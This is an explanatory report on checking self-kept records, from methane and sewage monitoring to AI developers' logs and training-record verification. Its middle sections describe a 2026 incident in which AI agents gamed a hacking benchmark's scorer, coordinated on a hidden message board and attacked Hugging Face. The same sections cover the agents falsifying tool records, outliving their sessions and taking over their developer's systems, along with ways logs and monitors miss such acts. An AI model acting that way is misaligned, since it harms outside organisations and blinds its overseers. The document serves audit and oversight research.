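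Suppose 990 of 1,000 sites each leak 1 kg an hour and the other ten each leak 100 kg. The ten leak 1,000 kg an hour in total, slightly more than the other 990 combined. If researchers estimate the average rate from 50 randomly chosen sites, they will miss all ten large leaks about 60% of the time. When that happens, they will estimate total emissions of 1,000 kg an hour instead of 1,990.

*US Oil and Gas System Emissions from Nearly One Million Aerial Site Measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) combined aircraft measurements with information from the ground. The 986,238 aerial measurements covered six regions that produce about half of US onshore oil and 29% of US gas (New England News Collaborative, 2024). The researchers estimated that the oil and gas industry loses an average of 2.95% of the gas it produces, nearly three times the EPA's figure of 1.01%. Sherwin told the Los Angeles Times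 that roughly 1% of sites produce about half of the emissions in most cases (*US energy industry methane emissions are triple what government thinks, study finds*, 2024).

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because six regions don't give a national average and the researchers have since released data and code for a correction to the paper. *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites* cites an earlier synthesis that put the industry's 2015 emissions 60% above the EPA's estimate, and 70% above it after the EPA revised the estimate downwards. The outside measurements put emissions above the official figures, but by different amounts.

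Operators' own inspections also find much less methane than aircraft do. In many places, regulations require operators to have crews search their sites for leaks. *The Efficacy of Methane Leak Detection and Repair (LDAR) Programs in Practice* compared these searches at 326 sites in 2021 with an independent aerial survey that autumn, which found 12 times as much methane. Two earlier comparisons that the paper cites found 3 to 26 times as much and 18 times as much. Part of the gap arises because crews look for unintended leaks, while an aircraft can also detect gas that a site releases by design. Those releases can also be poorly reported. *Methane Venting at Cold Heavy Oil Production with Sand (CHOPS) Facilities* found significant underreporting of vented gas at Canadian heavy-oil wells, where most of the vented gas came from the sheds that house the engines.

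Large leaks are often brief as well as rare. *Duration of super-emitting oil and gas methane sources* (2026) reports on two and a half weeks of repeated flights in 2024 over the New Mexico part of the Permian Basin, a huge oilfield. The flights found more than 500 sources that each released over 100 kg of methane an hour. Most releases lasted at least two hours, but only 18 sources kept emitting throughout the campaign. The large sources accounted for about half of the region's emissions (uncertainty range 37% to 73%). Researchers disagree about this share, and some estimate that facilities emitting less than 100 kg an hour produce most of a basin's emissions.

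If a site releases gas for two hours once a month, four short visits or flyovers a year at random times have roughly a 1% chance of catching it. *Intercomparison of Three Continuous Monitoring Systems on Operating Oil and Gas Sites* similarly notes that widely spaced surveys can't show how an intermittent source behaves over time. Across thousands of sites, though, aerial surveys will catch some releases in progress, which analysts can use to estimate the total. Aerial surveys are therefore much better at showing that an emissions inventory is too low than at ruling out releases at any particular site.

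The inventories went wrong mainly by averaging emissions, while the ground surveys mainly missed some of them, a problem that infrequent visits made worse. Aerial measurements revealed both problems. All of this could happen without anyone hiding a leak, and many operators probably didn't know about theirs.

### Sewage spills in the operators' own flow data

English water companies are allowed to release untreated sewage into rivers in circumstances such as heavy rain, but they must report it. For years, many overflow pipes had no device to record when they were discharging. *Detection of untreated sewage discharges to watercourses using machine learning* (Hammond et al., 2021) used the operators' records of how much treated water left their plants to look for unrecorded spills.

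The flow from a treatment plant normally rises and falls over the day as people wake up, go out and come home. During a spill the pattern changes, because the plant treats only part of what arrives and the rest leaves by another route. The researchers trained software to recognise the pattern on days with known spills, then applied it to 11 years of records from two plants. It identified 926 possible spills that nobody had reported.

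The unreported spills are inferred, since nobody watched the sewage enter the river. Eleven years at two plants is about 8,000 days of records, so even a 1% false alarm rate would produce around 80 false spills. That would still leave hundreds of real spills that went unreported. Two plants are too few to estimate how common unreported spills are in the rest of the country.

As with the pollution alerts, the evidence came from the audited party. The companies kept the flow data to run their plants, and it contained traces of events missing from their spill reports. Using existing data makes the method cheap, but an operator who knew about the test could defeat it more easily than satellite monitoring, by altering the flow data or storing only daily totals.

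### Where self-reported data held up

These studies also found a lot of monitoring that worked. Zou found no gap at sites that took daily readings. Mu and colleagues did not flag 88% of the monitors they tested, which produced readings at the same rate before, during and after alerts. Technology Networks reports that Sherwin's team's methane estimates were equal to or lower than the EPA's in the parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado it surveyed.

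Outside measurements can also show that an industry has improved. The Salata Institute's *Seasonality and Declining Intensity of Methane Emissions* used satellite data to estimate that methane emissions from the Permian Basin fell from 5.2% of gas production in 2019 to 3.2% in 2023, as production surged while total emissions changed little from year to year. These measurements would have independently supported an operator's claim to be leaking less per unit of gas.

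The well-known failures are a biased sample. Researchers tend to look where they suspect a problem, journals prefer striking results, and newspapers rarely report that a water company's spill records were accurate. The cases of Volkswagen and the Jersey City monitor therefore don't show that most self-kept records are misleading.

The monitor study gives a better idea of how common the problem is, because the researchers tested every monitor that met their criteria instead of starting with suspects. About 7% of monitors had suspicious gaps, after subtracting the 5% that chance would produce. That figure covers only one kind of gap in one country's air monitoring and would not include agencies that cheated in other ways. Still, the study suggests that the problem affects a minority of monitors and is concentrated where the penalties for a bad reading are highest, which is where an auditor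 would most want to look.

### What carries over to AI records

The lesson about schedules also applies to AI evaluations. OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators cover a particular training run or a fixed number of weeks, and its staff know which run or weeks are covered. Their conduct while the evaluators are present is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the year, though they may behave no differently. Evaluators should ask for records from before the agreement began.

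AI developers also have less excuse for intermittent monitoring. The EPA accepted one reading in six because someone had to handle every filter. Computers can record each action an agent takes at very little cost, so a developer can keep continuous records and let auditors choose which parts to examine. Those records should also be detailed. Hammond and colleagues could search for old spills only because the plants had stored their flow readings as well as the daily totals.

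Auditors could use the test for suspicious gaps almost unchanged. They would list every period when a developer's logging was down and compare it with the dates of security alerts, large training jobs or complaints from outside companies. Suppose logging is down 2% of the time, but five of ten security alerts fall within those periods. If outages and alerts were unrelated, that much overlap would happen less than once in a million times. The auditor would then know which hours to ask about, but the overlap would not prove misconduct, because one software crash could both stop the logging and trigger an alert.

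Some of the best methods for checking self-kept monitoring in other industries have no equivalent in AI. Pollution drifts beyond a factory's grounds, so a satellite can measure it without the company's permission, whereas an agent that tampers with a file inside its developer's network may leave no trace outside it. Air pollution is also similar at neighbouring sites. Mu and colleagues could explain 81% of the variation in a monitor's particulate readings using other monitors within 20 miles, which gave them a reasonable estimate for many missing days. A missing transcript can't be reconstructed from neighbouring ones, because one agent may attack a server while a thousand others do routine work.

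The pollution studies also relied on repetition. Zou could detect a 1.6% difference because hundreds of counties had repeated the same behaviour for thirteen years. There are only a few leading AI developers, and the worst event at one of them might happen only once. No statistical test that compares averages will detect a single escape, so the auditor needs a record of the event itself.

Nobody yet knows whether serious misconduct by AI agents is as concentrated as methane leaks. If it is, auditors will depend on software to find the few transcripts that matter, and they will need to know how much the software misses. Methane researchers test their aircraft by releasing known amounts of gas and checking what the sensors detect. An auditor could test the software in a similar way, by planting transcripts of known misconduct among the ordinary ones and counting how many it finds. This would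 measure only how well the software finds the kinds of misconduct the auditor thought to plant.

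## What company logs showed and missed in the AI incidents of 2026

After the break-in at Hugging Face, a serious AI incident in the summer of 2026, three outside researchers were able to check how much was missing from the transcripts OpenAI had selected for them. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI's first selection accounted for only about a quarter of the messages its agents had exchanged about the attack. The researchers could measure this because the agents had left those messages on a server, and each message should have matched an action in some agent's transcript.

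### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which asks an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some agents with impossible tasks found they could leave messages on a server that supplied them with software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the server as a message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

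Wijk and colleagues report that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how ExploitGym's scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate flags within four hours, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's own technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find the solutions. The two teams read records of the same events and described the motive differently, which is a good reason to have more than one team review such records.

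### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and on 29 July it agreed on seven questions with the researchers. The first six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed it, and how they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI added, was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed.

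This left out much of what METR had asked for in its July proposal. The researchers could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, and two related sets of events. Agents had been using improvised message boards during training since May, and on 19 July agents took over parts of OpenAI's own systems.

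OpenAI planned a two-day visit. The researchers made three visits totalling six days, because they kept pointing out gaps in the data and OpenAI invited them back.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Message-board data | What the researchers reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 reconstructed entries, then a dump of 1.2 million late on the last day | They couldn't draw confident conclusions |
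| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | The 1.2 million entries | The transcripts held a minority of the attack activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The 1.2 million entries | The transcripts held the vast majority of the activity |

The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for datasets and OpenAI's staff retrieved them. On 3 August, the researchers sent a detailed list of the wider data they would need to be confident they had seen the whole attack. OpenAI said providing it would take substantial extra time and chose to continue with the existing transcripts. The researchers had offered that option, provided their report described what was missing. OpenAI changed this decision on 12 August, after its own staff repeated the researchers' check on a larger sample.

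Wijk and colleagues also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but couldn't question the main model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which they call HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant that Wijk and colleagues could read HPIM's explanations for its actions but couldn't test how it behaved in a similar situation.

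The publication terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information except a high-level description of the work's scope and terms. OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. It also removed some context about how it had trained HPIM. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, but readers have to rely on the researchers' judgment of what was important. METR took no payment, but the team used free computing credits worth about $400,000.

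### Tracing messages to their authors

OpenAI had assembled the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. That was a sensible way to find examples of the attack, but it gave no indication of how many other examples existed. During their second visit, the researchers measured this as follows:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from the message-board dump, leaving out files.
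2. They used the surrounding context to decide which messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Fifteen did.
3. They searched the 285 transcripts for the agent that had written each of the fifteen.

If the transcripts had been complete, all fifteen messages would have had an author among them. The researchers found three.

That suggests the transcripts covered 20% of the attack messages, but fifteen messages is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 4% to 48%. At 4.3% coverage, there would be a 2.5% chance of finding three or more authors, and at 48.1% there would be the same chance of finding three or fewer. The interval is very wide, but all of it is below half, which supports the researchers' statement that they had a minority of the activity.

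OpenAI then searched more closely for the same fifteen messages and found six of the authors. With six of fifteen, the confidence interval runs from 16% to 68%, which no longer rules out a majority. A confidence interval accounts for chance in which messages were drawn, but not for authors that a search misses, and the first search had missed three.

To get a better estimate, OpenAI sampled 2,000 messages at random and kept the roughly 300 that were very clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of these to the 285 transcripts. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/300) = 0.025, so the 95% confidence interval is about 20% to 30%. The true figure is probably slightly higher, because OpenAI's search missed some authors too. OpenAI deserves credit for producing the firmest evidence that its own selection had been inadequate.

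For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule: it supplied every ExploitGym transcript by the two models from 7 to 13 July that mentioned both the message board's folder name and the prefix that agents put on their messages. This produced 1,196 transcripts. Roughly 180 of them must have been in the earlier set, since the two sets together contained about 1,300. The first search had also used the folder name as one of its indicators. This suggests that the first set was small because someone had narrowed it down, not because the other transcripts were hard to recognise.

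The researchers drew a fresh sample of 100 messages, this time on any subject, and looked for their authors in the larger set. They found the exact action that had written 93 of them. They believed that agents in the set were responsible for another six, though they couldn't find the actions. They could not trace the last one. (Their itemised list of these results adds up to 101, so one message may appear twice.)

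| Transcripts | Who searched | Authors or actions found | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 | The researchers | 3 of 15 authors | 20% | 4–48% |
| About 285 | OpenAI, more closely | 6 of 15 authors | 40% | 16–68% |
| About 285 | OpenAI, larger sample | About 75 of 300 authors | 25% | 20–30% |
| About 1,300 | The researchers | 99 of 100 authors | 99% | 95–100% |
| About 1,300 | The researchers | 93 of 100 actions | 93% | 86–97% |

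Wijk and colleagues concluded from the last two results that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the message board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. Both figures are reasonable best estimates, but a sample of 100 can't rule out slightly lower ones.

The two figures differ because some of the agents' transcripts were incomplete. Some stopped early. One agent left a program running that posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. Other transcripts lost their most recent entries when the agent's working environment restarted. Two of the sampled messages came from an agent that had been restarted this way, and the agent later mentioned in its reasoning that it saw messages under its own name that it didn't remember sending. Using a separate method, the researchers estimated that restarts had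 erased the record of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the message board.

### What the fuller data changed

After their second visit, the researchers were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. They had thousands of messages about it, but these were hard to understand without knowing who wrote and read each one and what the readers did next. With the fuller set of transcripts, they could follow an assignment from one agent to another and reconstruct how the large joint projects had developed.

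On the third visit, the researchers also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the message board, was an agent's name. They had taken it for a stage in one of the projects, and so had missed the most important coordinator. The name usually referred to one agent, which sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active and organised much of the research into fooling the scorer.

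The scale of the attack also became much clearer. A search of the full set found about 700 attackers, too many for investigators to have counted from 285 transcripts. If the investigation had ended in early August, the published report could have been accurate about every transcript it discussed and disclosed its gaps, but still left readers with a poor idea of what had happened.

### Weaknesses in the message-board check

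The message board was well suited to checking the transcripts, because the agents wrote to it for their own purposes and OpenAI had not planned for it to exist. But OpenAI stored the board and supplied the researchers with a copy it made on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents forged administrator credentials for the package server on 13 July and took over the machine that hosted it on 19 July. The researchers saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the board. They couldn't rule it out, partly because they had no transcripts from 19 July. If OpenAI had given an outsider a fingerprint of the board on 13 July, the researchers could have ruled out any later change.

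The check started from messages and looked for matching transcripts, so it also could not detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting anything, or messages that were missing from the board. To find missing messages, the researchers would have had to start from the transcripts and look for each message in the dump.

They did collect messages from the transcripts for another purpose, and found about 110,000 that seemed distinct, compared with roughly 70,000 messages and files in the dump. They attributed the excess partly to duplicates and mostly to agents' messages that the server had refused, for instance because they were too long. That is plausible, but deleted messages would also have increased the excess. An auditor could tell refused messages from deleted ones by checking in each transcript whether the server had accepted the message.

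OpenAI estimated that the folder holding the main board contained at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages on the package server. This was consistent with the researchers' understanding, though they didn't investigate it carefully. Agents also exchanged files through outside services, which the dump didn't cover.

Hugging Face had a record of the attack that OpenAI neither wrote nor stored. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical account, which describes about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered them from a code sandbox the agents had used and matched them with logs from its own platform. It had to decipher most of the commands because the agents had encrypted them. An auditor could draw 100 of these actions at random and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. This would measure how much of the attack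 the transcripts covered, which is a better test than how much of the conversation about the attack they covered.

### Transcripts as evidence after the attack

Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts, at least 96, contained tool records that the agents had falsified. Every case they found was a small test and easy to spot. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. But skilful falsification might leave no detectable trace, and their search missed at least one case they knew about, so the 7% is a minimum.

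OpenAI told the researchers that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw nothing to suggest otherwise. But a transcript could match exactly what OpenAI's systems had saved and still be wrong about what an agent did. A hash chain would not have revealed the errors, because the entries were already false when the system wrote them, as in the Hearsay experiment with a dishonest harness.

A transcript is still strong evidence of what an agent was trying to do. The agents showed much interest in changing the record of their actions but little in disguising their reasoning, so the reasoning was often more reliable than the record. The researchers don't know why the agents left their reasoning mostly undisguised, and later models might disguise it. An auditor should confirm any action that matters on a machine the agent didn't control, such as the server it claims to have contacted.

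OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the researchers found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These statements are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the one it exported. OpenAI may also have meant attempts to change earlier entries, and the researchers didn't see any of those succeed either. An auditor could resolve this by asking OpenAI which log its monitors read and comparing that log with the exported transcripts.

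### Using one of the models involved to read the transcripts

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one million tokens, which is about 750,000 words. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The researchers had six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents.

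Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as roughly 5% of the agents in the attack. They made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not highlight the most important findings.

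The summarising agents' judgement was a bigger problem. In one episode, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The agent that summarised this episode did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had a second agent review the episode, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the attacker had approval from the other agents. The researchers saw no sign that either summarising or reviewing agent was lying, but said they might not have noticed if one had been. They also warned that their report could make the agents involved in the attack sound more reasonable than they were.

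The researchers could check some of the AI's work fairly rigorously. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so software estimated them from clock readings that agents happened to encounter. To test the method, the researchers hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from the others. The median error was about 12 seconds, and the largest was around nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the true times for 20 actions, and most of the estimates were within a few minutes. Auditors can't check a summary of an agent's motives this way, because no file records the correct answer.

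The researchers had AI search the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour. They didn't have time to read much of the output from three of the searches, including the one for agents evading security checks.

Even so, nobody could have done a comparable investigation by hand in the time available. The researchers could have reduced the risk by giving a sample of the same transcripts to a model from another company and examining every disagreement.

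### How the incidents came to light

Anthropic discovered similar incidents soon after OpenAI disclosed its own. The table shows who noticed each event first and how long the company took to find out. Two of the OpenAI events came before the attack on Hugging Face, and one came after.

| Company and event | When it happened | Who noticed first | Delay before the company knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents in training leave each other messages and reach the internet | First message 12 May; internet access by 26 May | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | About two weeks from the first message |
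| OpenAI: agents gain administrator control of the package server | 26 June | OpenAI's security monitoring, 27 June | One day to the first alert; nine days until staff recognised the takeover |
| OpenAI: agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, around 13 July | Nine days from the first command on Hugging Face's servers |
| OpenAI: agents take over parts of OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | Same day |
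| Anthropic: models break into three organisations during hacking tests | Earliest in April | Anthropic, rereading transcripts on 23–24 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |

Hugging Face detected the attack with software that uses language models to sort through security telemetry. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly described an attack by a swarm of autonomous agents. But the company didn't know which model the attacker had used, and wondered whether it was an openly available one. Its logs could show what the agents did to its servers, but not who had started the agents.

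The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems. The following day, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files those earlier agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two of them while dealing with the break-in. The programmer Simon Willison called this his favourite detail of the story in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. The two companies had reconciled their records almost by accident, and neither could have identified the culprit as easily alone.

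Anthropic found its three incidents only by rereading its test transcripts. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, it began on 23 July, after learning of OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified all three by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its models had reached the internet while using a test environment that another company supplied, and then gained access to real systems.

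According to a passage quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had been involved in the incidents, four of them against the same organisation. An auditor who read 300 transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 1% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Anthropic found them quickly because it already knew what to search for.

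Outside records are also of limited use when the victim doesn't notice the break-in. Fortune (2026) reports that two of the three organisations Anthropic's models broke into hadn't previously detected the activity, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Their servers may have logged the break-ins even so. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own detection software, but Anthropic's models got into the other organisations by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and an organisation with weak passwords probably won't be good at noticing intruders either. A regulator who waited for victims to complain could have learned about the Hugging Face attack promptly and heard nothing about the others.

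### Events nobody logged and events nobody read

At OpenAI, the restarts erased records of some activity, several transcripts ended too soon, and the agents falsified some entries. The transcripts still recorded a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. If anyone had been reading them at the time, they would have had more than enough evidence to see that hundreds of agents were attacking another company.

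OpenAI had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but had focused it on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research tests like ExploitGym. After the attack, OpenAI searched through millions of past training and test runs. It found that, during a training run that contributed to HPIM, agents had increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch. Serious unauthorised communication between agents had also become more common. This evidence had been accumulating in OpenAI's logs for months, and Anthropic's earliest incident had been in its transcripts since April.

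In other cases, people at OpenAI saw the evidence and underestimated it. An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. After the alert on 27 June, responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym test were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders shut it down, rebuilt it with new protections and reported the flaw to the server's maker. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate the significance of the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents set up a new message board the next day.

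A tamper-evident log would have made little difference here, because nobody had rewritten the evidence. An embedded evaluator who knew about the 27 June alert might have objected to continuing the test, but one who relied on OpenAI's incident reports might never have heard about the alert.

An auditor can account for unread logs by splitting *d*, the probability that the records would show an escape if one had occurred, into two factors: the probability *r* that the log captures the escape, and the probability *s* that somebody then reads the entry and recognises what it means. If *r* is 0.93 but the company examines only one transcript in a hundred, *d* is at most 0.93 × 0.01, or about 0.009. If that company truthfully reports that it knows of no escapes, the auditor should lower the odds of an escape by less than 1%. Perfect logging would raise that limit on *d* only to 0.01. Reading every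 transcript with software that recognises half of the logged escapes would raise *d* to about 0.47.

### OpenAI's defence and its critics

OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But it stresses that the incident involved an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package server. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, running the models with the software and instructions of a commercial product could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

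The company was also fairly open once it knew what had happened. It disclosed its role within about a day, gave outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and let them come back when the first set proved inadequate. Wijk and colleagues call this an excellent precedent and say the staff they dealt with were forthcoming.

Critics find both the monitoring and the disclosure inadequate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not know its agents had broken into another company until a week later, and that its report omits the exact instructions it gave them. Hugging Face had published code and evidence from its systems, but OpenAI's report included neither and illustrated the agents' messages with a hypothetical example.

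Others object to the terms of the outside investigation. Three people had six days to examine seven questions about a period that OpenAI had chosen, with help from a model that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could redact the result and decide whether to invite the same people again. Some of these critics want AI incidents to have investigators with the powers of air crash investigators. Their objection to the scope is strong, since the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems was arguably as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, and no outsider has published a comparable study of it. Any claim that the investigation was a formality would be weaker, because the researchers showed that the company's first selection was seriously incomplete and published the figures.

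OpenAI's claim about how well its monitoring will work in future most needs an outside check. The company has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Confirming OpenAI's claims was outside the researchers' scope. Even if this claim is true, an alert is only useful if staff act on it, and in June they let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

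An outsider could test the claim by replaying the July transcripts through the monitor and recording when the first serious alert appears. The test should also include several thousand ordinary runs. A monitor that would have raised the alarm on 10 July is much less useful if it also raises a false alarm every hour, because staff would soon learn to ignore it.

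## Whether a training record can be checked against the model it produced

Training is a calculation that someone else can repeat. If a developer hands over the data, code, settings and checkpoints from a run, a verifier can redo some or all of it and check whether it produces the developer's model. An auditor who doubts a transcript of an agent's actions doesn't have this option and has to find another record of the same events. Researchers call the materials from a training run a "training transcript", but "training record" is clearer because they have little in common with an agent's transcript.

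A check of this kind might support three quite different claims:

- The record yields this model, so anyone who followed it would end up with these weights.
- The developer added nothing to the run, such as data or training steps that the record leaves out.
- The developer carried out no other run, such as the training of a second model that it has told nobody about.

Researchers have made real progress on showing that the recorded training produced the model. Ruling out small unrecorded additions to that training is much harder, and even a perfect record of one run is no evidence that there wasn't another run.

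### Rerunning parts of the work

Jia and colleagues introduced the basic method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted to help owners prove that they had trained a model someone else had stolen, and to help companies that spread training across other people's machines check that those machines had done the work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes the method roughly as follows:

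1. During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints and a list of the data it used between them.
2. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random, as they should before any training.
3. The verifier chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
4. For each pair, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, trains it on the listed data, and measures how far the result is from the later checkpoint.
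5. The segment passes if the distance is below a set tolerance. Some tolerance is necessary because two machines rarely produce exactly the same weights.

Rerunning 2% of the segments takes about 2% of the compute used for the original training. But like any random check, it will probably miss a handful of false segments among thousands.

Jia and colleagues assumed the attacker was a thief who wants to claim a model without paying to train it. An AI developer under audit is a more dangerous attacker because it has the genuine record to work from and might be willing to spend twice the cost of the training run on a convincing false one.

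Even the easier problem turned out to be hard. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes later research in which false proofs passed the checks and were easy to produce. A record could therefore pass every test the verifier tried and still be false. Nobody had proved that forgery was difficult, and a full remedy may require a better understanding of the mathematics of training. The early scheme also left too many choices to the developer and tested too little of the training run.

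Later designs reduced both weaknesses. *SciCheck* (2026) requires the trainer to commit to the checkpoints before anyone chooses which segments to rerun, by publishing a Merkle root at the end of each pass through the data. The verifier then selects segments using a random number generated after publication, such as the hash of the next block in a public blockchain. The trainer keeps the selected segments and deletes the rest, which saves a lot of storage but means that an investigator who later becomes suspicious of a deleted segment cannot rerun it.

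Shavit points out that the verifier also benefits because the developer must commit to a record first, without knowing every test that will be applied to it. Verifiers could keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods.

### Signs of recent data in the weights

Choi and colleagues developed a test that takes little enough compute to apply to every segment. It relies on their finding that, just after training on a piece of text, a language model predicts that text a little better than similar text it has never seen, and that this advantage fades as training continues.

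They measure this memorisation by subtracting the model's loss on an example from its average loss on held-out examples, which the developer doesn't train on. Suppose the average held-out loss stays at 3.2. If the loss on one example falls from 3.2 at one checkpoint to 2.9 at the next, memorisation has risen from 0 to 0.3, which suggests that the model trained on that example in between. In a genuine record, the data from each segment should show the most memorisation at the checkpoint immediately after it.

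The same measurements can show whether a developer skipped data it claims to have used, such as safety examples it wants credit for. The verifier sets a threshold for the jump in memorisation so that 10% of held-out examples fall below it. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so if the developer skipped a fraction λ of a segment, at least λ × 10% of the segment's examples should fall below the threshold. If only 1% do, the developer skipped at most about a tenth of the segment. In tests that left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data, this estimate consistently distinguished the altered segments from complete ones.

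Choi and colleagues also prevent the developer from choosing the starting weights and data order. The developer must compute a fingerprint of the whole dataset, combine it with a short random number, and feed the result into a public random-number generator that sets the weights and the order. Changing a single character in the dataset would produce a completely different order. If the checkpoints fit the declared order much better than a random one, it is very hard for the developer to substitute a different dataset afterwards.

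For each segment, the verifier computes four sets of losses, each on 1% as many examples as the segment contains. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same example, so the total is 4 × 1%/3, or about 1.3% of the compute used for training. The developer must fix its data order and save its random seeds, but can otherwise train as usual. The verifier also reruns any segment that looks suspicious, which takes extra compute.

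The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. Choi and colleagues also found the memorisation effect in published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion weights. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

The method's defences stopped every attack published at the time, but the paper gives no proof that they would stop new ones. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because much of the data doesn't exist until the model produces it, so the developer can't fix its order in advance. This is a serious gap now that outside evaluators at OpenAI are looking mainly at a reinforcement learning run.

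### Snapshots from randomly chosen chips

Shavit's own proposal starts from the chips, so the developer can't simply leave a run out of the records it hands over. Governments would use it to enforce rules on large training runs. It would work like this:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses the work and copies whatever part of a model's weights is in memory. The developer stores the copy, and the chip stores its fingerprint.
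2. Inspectors choose chips at random from a list of all the chips the developer owns. They confirm each serial number, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
3. For every fingerprint, the developer has to produce the matching copy and a training record that leads to those weights.
4. The verifier tests the record, for example by rerunning segments, and checks whether the run broke any rules.

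The timing has to be random because a developer that knew when the next snapshot was due could load innocent weights just before it.

If 1% of the chips hold evidence of a forbidden run, 300 random inspections will miss all of it about 5% of the time. A run of a given size occupies a smaller share of a larger stock of chips, so larger stocks need more inspections. Shavit calculated how many inspections a verifier would need each year for a 90% chance of catching a run, assuming NVIDIA H100 chips that each save a snapshot every ten days on average.

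| Operations in the forbidden run | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (the size of GPT-3's training run) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

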